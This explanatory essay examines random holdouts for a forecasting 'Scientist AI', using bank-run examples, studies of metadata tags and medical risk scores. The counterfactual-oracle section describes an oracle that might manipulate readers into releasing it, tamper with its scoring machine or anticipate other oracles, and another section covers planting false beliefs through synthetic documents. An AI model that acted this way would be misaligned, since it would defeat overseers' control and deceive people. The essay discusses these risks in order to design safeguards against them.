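*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper effect with artificial sentences. Each tag identified which of 32 combinations of grammar rules had produced a sentence, and the researchers hid the tags in about half the training examples. Given the first five symbols of a sentence and no tag, a model trained without tags completed it correctly 81 percent of the time, while a model trained with full tags never did. Given 50 symbols, the two were almost equal, at 83 and 82 percent. Training with tags had made the model worse at working out the rules from a short prompt.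 A Predictor trained on exposure tags might have similar trouble with a short question that doesn't mention whether anyone will see the answer.

The best time to introduce tags may depend on how developers plan to use them. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested a set of safety measures that included markers on harmful text. Introducing the measures at the start of training gave the safest results when the markers steered the finished model's writing. Otherwise, introducing them midway through training worked best.

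A tag that distinguishes only exposed from unexposed records may be too coarse. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses or detailed quality scores matched one trained on 100 billion without them, while a quality score with three levels made no noticeable difference. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) had reported the same gain from web addresses and none from coarse quality or topic labels. When Fan and colleagues combined two useful tags, the final model did no better than one without tags and didn't seem to use either tag consistently. This is a concern for records that carry both a source and an exposure tag. But these experiments measured how fast models learned, and a coarse tag could still be useful if it helped predict the outcome.

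A network can also recognise a tag without taking it into account when it learns. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned language models on artificial documents that supported false claims. Each document began with a warning that it was meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The models easily recognised the documents as false when asked.

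One possible reason is that every artificial document carried the warning, so a model could learn to predict the documents without using the warning. Bank records would have different tags, so a network could lower its error by using them. For the 1,000 banks in the lottery, a network that ignores the tag and always answers 60 percent has a mean squared error of 0.24. One that answers 80 percent for exposed banks and 30 percent for the others has an error of 0.18.

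Models can learn to rely more on a tag if they are trained on enough examples. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents that each began with a false fact inside a special tag. As the number of training facts grew, the model became more likely to treat new facts in that position as true, though results varied between tests.

Nobody has reported a test of exposure tags in a Scientist AI. As an early trial of the design, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on the kind of data they propose, then checking its understanding with pairs of questions that differ in one respect. Developers could include pairs that differ only in the exposure tag. The staged games with volunteers would be a good source of pairs with known answers.

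### What a correct tag leaves unknown

A correct tag records that an answer was present. It doesn't record what would have happened without the answer.

The lottery made it possible to estimate the forecast's effect by comparing exposed and unexposed banks. If the supervisor had published forecasts only for the weakest banks, the same rates of 80 and 30 percent would reflect both the forecasts and the banks' condition. The 500 fragile banks in Worlds A and B are an even harder case, because all would have the same tag in both worlds. But their log entries would show a release probability of 1, which the guardrail could use as a sign that its estimate of their run rate without a forecast depends on assumptions or on evidence from other banks.

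## Withholding some answers to keep unaffected data

If the supervisor publishes a forecast for every fragile bank, even a perfect log will contain no fragile banks without a published forecast. To learn how often fragile banks suffer runs when nobody has seen a forecast, the supervisor has to leave some forecasts unpublished. These cases form a holdout, a set of cases for which the system computes an answer but withholds it. Choosing them at random makes them comparable with the rest.

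### Fifty unpublished forecasts

In a Scientist AI, a holdout could work as follows.

1. The Predictor answers two questions about each bank: how likely a run is if the supervisor publishes the forecast, and how likely it is if the supervisor publishes nothing.
2. The guardrail blocks any forecast that is too dangerous to release. Those banks stay out of the lottery, because they differ from the others.
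3. The Scaffold draws lots among the remaining banks. For one in ten it releases nothing, and it logs both the draw and the 10 percent chance.
4. Nobody sees the withheld forecasts until the outcomes are on record. That includes the supervisor's inspectors, who might otherwise visit the banks that look worst.
5. Developers add the outcomes to the next dataset, tagged to show which forecasts the lottery withheld. They can keep some of these cases out of training and use them as a test.

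Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to use explicit, audited criteria to choose what it releases, and a lottery with a stated probability is easy to audit.

Worlds A and B were indistinguishable because all 500 fragile banks had received a forecast of 0.8. Suppose the lottery withholds 50 of those forecasts. In World A, where forecasts have no effect, about 40 of the 50 banks will suffer runs. In World B, where forecasts frighten depositors, about 15 will. Chance typically moves either number by only about three, so the two results are easy to tell apart. If 40 banks suffer runs, the records are about 400 billion times as probable in World A as in World B, and a learner that initially considered the worlds equally likely raises its predicted probability of a run at a bank without a forecast from 0.55 to 0.80. Even ten withheld forecasts would usually be enough. Eight runs among ten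 banks favour World A by about 200 to 1, and three runs favour World B by about 340 to 1.

Developers should compare the outcomes for withheld forecasts with the Predictor's estimate that assumes no publication. In World B, a forecast of 0.8 is correct for the banks whose forecasts were published but far too high for the others, only 30 percent of which suffer runs. This doesn't make the Predictor wrong, because 0.8 was its estimate of what would happen after publication.

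A lottery also makes it safer to ask what would happen if nobody saw an answer. In an earlier example, this premise raised the probability of a financial emergency from 1 to 50 percent, because people almost always saw the forecasts on ordinary days. If a lottery withholds one forecast in ten, unseen forecasts are no longer unusual, and the same calculation gives just under 2 percent. A user who asks what would happen if the lottery withheld the forecast gets exactly 1 percent, because the draw is independent of emergencies.

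### The counterfactual oracle

Random withholding was first proposed as a way to control a much more dangerous kind of system. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assumed, as a worst case, that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it tries to maximise a reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement.

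Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After each question, a random event called an erasure occurs with some small probability. If there is no erasure, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

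R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because answers with readers always score zero. The Oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was public, the company made 70 percent of that profit plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from cases where the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, and its error on those cases fell to zero. Its error on public cases did not, because it was predicting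 what would have happened without publication. Repeated retraining on the public cases would have led it to predict 10.5 for this company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The scheme needs questions whose outcomes somebody will measure even after the answer is erased. For example, if the question is whether a treatment works, doctors also have to try the treatment in the cases where the answer was erased.

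*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a 2019 forum post by Wei Dai, explains the idea in more familiar terms. The Oracle learns from labelled examples, its answers don't influence the labels, it never stops learning, and its training cases are chosen at random. Dai credits Paul Christiano with the argument for random selection. The Oracle answers before the training cases are selected, so if it can't predict the selection, it can't behave differently on those cases. Good behaviour on the training cases is therefore evidence that it also behaves well on the others.

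Dai lists several remaining problems. The world may change, and the network may answer badly while it adapts. Training may also produce a network that pursues something other than a good score on the current case. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable system might look for ways to tamper with it. Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller if the answer stays in isolated storage until an independent label arrives. But he accepted that the ideal result would be a rather unnatural agent that ignores any influence it has over the label.

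Another commenter described a learning method that scrambles a model's parameters whenever it fails. Models that last a long time under this method tend to behave in ways that make later cases easier. A holdout doesn't entirely prevent this, because forecasts the supervisor published last year may have calmed depositors in general, which would make this year's withheld banks more predictable too. The commenters agreed that ordinary gradient descent has no obvious way to reward such effects.

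A Scientist AI isn't supposed to pursue rewards, so it needs a holdout mainly to get unaffected data. It would also keep the records that the counterfactual oracle ignores. In the company example, the unread cases show that the profit would have been 6, and the public cases show how much a prediction adds to it.

If developers compared finished versions of the model on cases where its answers had been withheld, they would give no direct credit for self-fulfilling forecasts. Even so, under Bengio and colleagues' rules, developers could use the outcomes of those cases to choose among checkpoints only in a later training run, as part of that run's fixed dataset.

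*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose real answers are never erased, because erasure happens only in the model it uses for planning. That model still has to predict correctly what happens when nobody reads an answer, but without real cases of unread answers, it has little data to learn this from.

### Small effects need large holdouts

Worlds A and B are easy to tell apart because the forecasts either do nothing or add 50 percentage points. Smaller effects require many more cases. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. With two groups of equal size, each then needs about

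n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the run rates without and with a forecast. The table assumes a rate of 30 percent without one.

| Run rate with a forecast | Banks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12 |
| 50% | 91 |
| 40% | 354 |
| 33% | 3,760 |
| 31% | About 33,300 |

A supervisor who had 500 suitable banks a year and withheld half the forecasts would need 15 years to tell a rate of 30 percent from one of 33 percent, and the banks and their depositors would have changed by then.

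Withholding a smaller share of forecasts leaves fewer people without one but takes longer. With one forecast in ten withheld, the same comparison needs about 20,500 banks in total (about 2,050 without a forecast and 18,400 with one), compared with 7,520 when the groups are equal.

Effects on rare disasters are even harder to detect. If releasing an answer doubles the chance of some harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000, detecting the change takes about 235,000 cases in each group. The guardrail is mainly meant to prevent severe harms, and many of these are at least this rare, so its estimates of them can rarely be checked directly with a holdout. A holdout can be used to check estimates of smaller and more frequent effects, such as how many depositors move their savings after reading a forecast, and the Predictor can use those when estimating larger effects.

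A Predictor can update on a small holdout before the result is statistically significant. The data shifts its posterior a little, and its answers should reflect the remaining uncertainty.

### The best size for a medical holdout

Medical statisticians have worked out how many patients should go without a risk score so that the next version has unaffected data. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, balance two costs. Patients in the holdout lose the benefit of the current score. If the holdout is too small, however, everyone else gets a poor score after the next update. For a population of N people and a holdout of n, the total cost is

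k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score came from a model trained on n cases. k₂ falls as n grows, but each extra case lowers it by less than the one before.

Suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, so that the cost falls towards some minimum c as the data grow. Setting the slope of the total cost to zero gives

n = √(aN / (k₁ − c)).

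The best holdout size therefore grows with the square root of the population. With a = 1 and k₁ − c = 0.01, it is 1,000 people out of 10,000 (10%) and 10,000 out of a million (1%). A widely used system therefore needs to hold out a much smaller percentage of people than a niche one.

The paper's main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks too, so doctors give it only to women who seem likely to need it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues considered a score updated every five years in a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year, which makes N about 400,000. They assumed that the tenth of women with the highest scores take aspirin. One estimation method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 women, or 2.6 percent of N, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. A more flexible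 method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases.

The two totals are almost the same because the cost curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a holdout that is slightly too large over one that is too small, since the cost can rise much faster when the holdout is too small. They had no access to the original patient data and estimated the learning curve from artificial data, so the exact sizes are only illustrative.

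Their figures imply that going without the score would cause roughly 17 to 32 extra cases among the women in the 10,271-person holdout. The whole scheme would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases compared with having no score.

They also model how the harm from inaccurate scores grows with the population. If a health service either never updates its score or retrains it on affected records, the harm rises at least in proportion to the population. With a holdout and sufficiently frequent updates, it can rise as slowly as the population to the two-thirds power, so a population 1,000 times larger could bring only 100 times the harm. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that more accurate scores lead to better treatment.

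With a Scientist AI, as in medicine, the holdout should come shortly before the next update, so that its records are fresh. Patients whose doctors saw a score but did nothing can't replace a holdout, because the doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated. Banks whose forecasts happened to attract no readers would be an equally poor substitute for banks chosen at random to have their forecasts withheld.

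### Moving a search result down one place

Researchers can sometimes measure a system's influence without its owner's help by randomly varying what people see. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this for search engines in *An engine not a camera*. Their question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

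Eighty-five people installed a browser extension that could rearrange a page of search results before it appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page unchanged or make one of several changes, such as swapping the first two results. This took about 40 milliseconds, too brief for users to notice, and anyone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. Over five months the extension recorded nearly 57,000 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

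Google's first result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual position and 24 percent when it appeared one place lower. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages that normally had ads or shopping boxes, those elements and a drop of one place together reduced its clicks by 66 percent. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 43 to 24 percent takes only about 93 searches per group, or somewhat more because one person's searches resemble each other.

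Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a ranking system learned only from clicks, its data would therefore support almost any order it had already used. Quality still mattered, since the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited the participants personally, so the sample wasn't representative, although the Commission had reported a similar effect in the British market when a result dropped two places. The analysis also assumes that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how the person responds to the next. This may not hold for large changes. During the Commission's investigation, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results.

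The extension tested six changes, far too few to show how people would respond to every possible ranking. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has established this by deploying one model after another in the real world. They point out that doing so could be very expensive or even unethical.

### Regions, periods and sealed forecasts

A supervisor could withhold forecasts by bank, by region or by period, or publish them all too late to have an effect.

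| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among banks | The two groups differ only by chance | Forecasts about other banks may still have an effect |
| Lottery among regions | Local news and habits stay within one group | There may be few regions, and they may differ |
| Lottery among periods | It can capture effects on the whole market | People remember earlier forecasts |
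| Sealed forecasts | The forecast can't influence the outcome | Nobody can use the forecast in time |

Withholding by region requires more banks because neighbouring banks tend to have similar outcomes. If each region has m banks and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 banks per region and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, which raises the requirement from 3,760 banks per group to about 13,000.

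Withholding by period has a similar problem. Ten years contain only 40 quarters, and if interest rates happened to rise mostly in quarters with published forecasts, the forecasts would appear to cause runs.

*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) used sealed forecasts. The group, based at ETH Zurich, believed it could recognise financial bubbles and estimate when they would end. In November and December 2009 the researchers wrote four such forecasts and kept them secret, but they immediately published a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of letters and numbers that would change if anyone altered the file. On 3 May 2010 they released the documents, and anyone could check that the fingerprints matched.

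They said they sealed the forecasts mainly because publishing them could have raised problems of liability, ethics and speculation, and because committing to reveal every forecast prevented them from showing only the successes. They judged that Brazil's stock index and gold changed course within the predicted periods. A European corporate bond index had changed course just before the forecast, and cotton showed no clear change.

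A supervisor could seal withheld forecasts in the same way, which would prove that nobody had adjusted them afterwards. A fingerprint of "0.8" alone would be easy to reverse, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 101 whole percentages and look for a match. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents this. But if every forecast were sealed, there would be no published ones to compare with, so the supervisor could measure how accurate the system is but not how its answers affect people.

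### Adding noise to a published number

The supervisor could also publish every forecast with a small random change, so every bank would still get one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can reveal the effect of nearby forecasts.

Suppose the Scaffold would normally publish 0.80 for a bank on the bank-run curve, but instead publishes either 0.75 or 0.85 at random. The run rates are then 81 and 90 percent, and detecting the difference takes about 264 banks per group. With forecasts of 0.79 and 0.81, it takes nearly 6,500 per group, so distorting each forecast less requires distorting more forecasts.

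Adding noise to a released forecast conflicts with honesty. A depositor who reads 0.85 gets a false idea of the Predictor's estimate, and the Scaffold introduced the error on purpose. Bengio and colleagues define honesty for the Predictor's own estimates, which the noise doesn't change, but the public sees only the released number. Withholding a forecast at least avoids stating anything false.

Random rounding is a partial solution. If the supervisor announces that it publishes only whole tenths and rounds up or down at random, an estimate of 0.76 becomes 0.8 with 60 percent probability and 0.7 with 40 percent probability. The published figures match its estimates on average, and readers know how precise they are. But readers may take a deliberately blurred forecast less seriously, in which case the experiment measures the effect of blurred forecasts.

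Withholding a forecast can also mislead depositors. Suppose the lottery withholds forecasts for 50 of 500 fragile banks and 50 of 500 sound banks, and the guardrail blocks forecasts for another 90 fragile banks. Of the 190 banks without a forecast, 140 are fragile, so depositors could reasonably treat a missing forecast as a warning. Announcing which forecasts the lottery withheld would protect the 50 sound banks but expose the 90 fragile banks whose forecasts the guardrail blocked. The supervisor could reduce the problem by publishing forecasts for only a minority of banks, so that a missing forecast is normal.

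### When forecasts reach the holdout anyway

Forecasts about neighbouring banks can still harm a bank that has no forecast of its own. Suppose a fragile bank in World B has a 30 percent chance of a run if the supervisor publishes nothing about any bank. If nine in ten similar banks receive a forecast of 0.8, the chance rises to 50 percent for a bank without a forecast and 80 percent for a bank with one. Comparing these two groups in a holdout of one bank in ten would give an effect of 30 percentage points, but the policy as a whole adds 50 points for a bank with a forecast.

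Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that resources are limited in the school districts that help students with a worrying prediction, so the extra help may leave less help for students in the holdout. The holdout then does worse than it would have without any predictions, which makes the predictions look more useful than they are.

One response is to publish different shares of forecasts in different regions, such as none, a third, two-thirds and all. If banks without a forecast have more runs where the share is higher, the difference measures the spillover. This requires regions that don't affect each other much, which may be hard to find in a national banking system. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider a medical version of the problem, in which doctors learn how a score works and start applying the same reasoning to patients without a score. Having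 different doctors treat the two groups would help.

Other AI systems can spoil a holdout too. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second Oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict what will happen when people read the second one's answer. A comment on Dai's post extends this warning to Oracles with different owners. If two forecasting services each withhold one answer in ten by separate lotteries, only 1 percent of banks get no forecast from either. With three services, the share falls to 0.1 percent. If all the services used the same lottery, the share would be 10 percent, but competitors would have to cooperate, perhaps by using a public source of random numbers.

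### Events that happen only once

Randomly withholding forecasts cannot show whether publishing a forecast of a particular war made that war more likely, because there is no comparable case in which the forecast was withheld. The same is true of a national banking crisis. Sornette and colleagues note that major crashes occur once or twice a decade at most, so testing forecasts of them would take too long "in relation to, say, an academic career".

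Sealing the forecast keeps it from influencing that one outcome, so the next dataset gains an unaffected record. It doesn't show how publishing the forecast would have changed the outcome, which the Predictor has to estimate from smaller events of the same kind. A crisis consists of many decisions by depositors, banks and investors, and a lottery can measure how a forecast affects some of them. Extrapolating from single banks to a national panic depends on the Predictor's causal theories, and no holdout can test that step. If those theories give different predictions for a one-off event, the posterior should remain uncertain, and a cautious guardrail would take that uncertainty into account.

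Rodemann and colleagues prove a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They also find that retraining on samples distorted by predictions can improve a model's guarantees. Developers therefore have a reason to record published forecasts even where they can't form a holdout.

### People who never got the warning

Withholding a warning does harm if the warning would have helped. Suppose 95 percent of fragile banks would suffer runs without a forecast, but publishing a forecast of 0.8 leads enough managers to raise cash that only 80 percent do. Withholding 50 forecasts then causes seven or eight additional runs. In World B, withholding the same 50 prevents 25 runs. The supervisor doesn't know which is true before the experiment, which is a fairly strong argument for holding the lottery.

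That argument usually doesn't apply in medicine, because doctors use a risk score on the assumption that it helps. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) reply in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that a health service violates some ethical principle whether it leaves a score to become outdated, retrains it on affected records or creates a holdout. Patients in a holdout keep access to every treatment, and their doctors still use their own judgement.

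Chislett and colleagues think a holdout could be acceptable for SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, but not for the Epic Sepsis Model. SPARRA predicts a patient's risk over the coming year, and family doctors weigh it with many other factors, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate for hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to a condition that can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues say a holdout there would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because patients who are already seriously ill cannot freely give it.

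Asking for volunteers respects people's choices but biases the data, because volunteers differ from everyone else. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random gives neighbours equal care but makes care depend on where people live. Choosing individuals at random gives the best data, but patients who don't know about this may reasonably expect their doctor to have a score. Chislett and colleagues add that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health service and that the question needs much more research.

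A supervisor can limit the harm by checking the results as they arrive and stopping early. Large effects do the most harm to people in a holdout, but they also take the fewest people to detect, probably only the first ten or twenty withheld cases. Analysts who check repeatedly need a stricter statistical threshold, since every check is another chance of a false alarm.

### Pressure to publish the important answers

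The answers people most want are often the most influential. Officials may accept a lottery to decide which small rural banks go without a forecast, but insist on forecasts for the largest banks. The holdout then contains no large banks, and the next Predictor has to estimate how their depositors would behave without a forecast.

Case-by-case exceptions are worse, because they also bias the data on the remaining banks. Suppose that without a forecast, half the fragile banks in World B have a 50 percent chance of a run and the other half have a 10 percent chance, for an average of 30 percent. The lottery selects 50 banks to go without forecasts, but an official publishes forecasts for the 25 weakest. The other 25 suffer runs at a rate of 10 percent. An analyst who took them as typical would conclude that forecasts add 70 percentage points to a fragile bank's risk of a run, when the average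 increase is 50.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, a health service has to manage with a less accurate one. A supervisor in that position could write down the exemptions before the draw, for example by excluding all banks above a certain size. The comparison would then be valid for the smaller banks, and the log would record that large banks could not have been in the holdout. If officials can tolerate a small risk, they could instead withhold one important forecast in a hundred. With 20 large banks and one forecast each a year, about one case would be withheld every five years.
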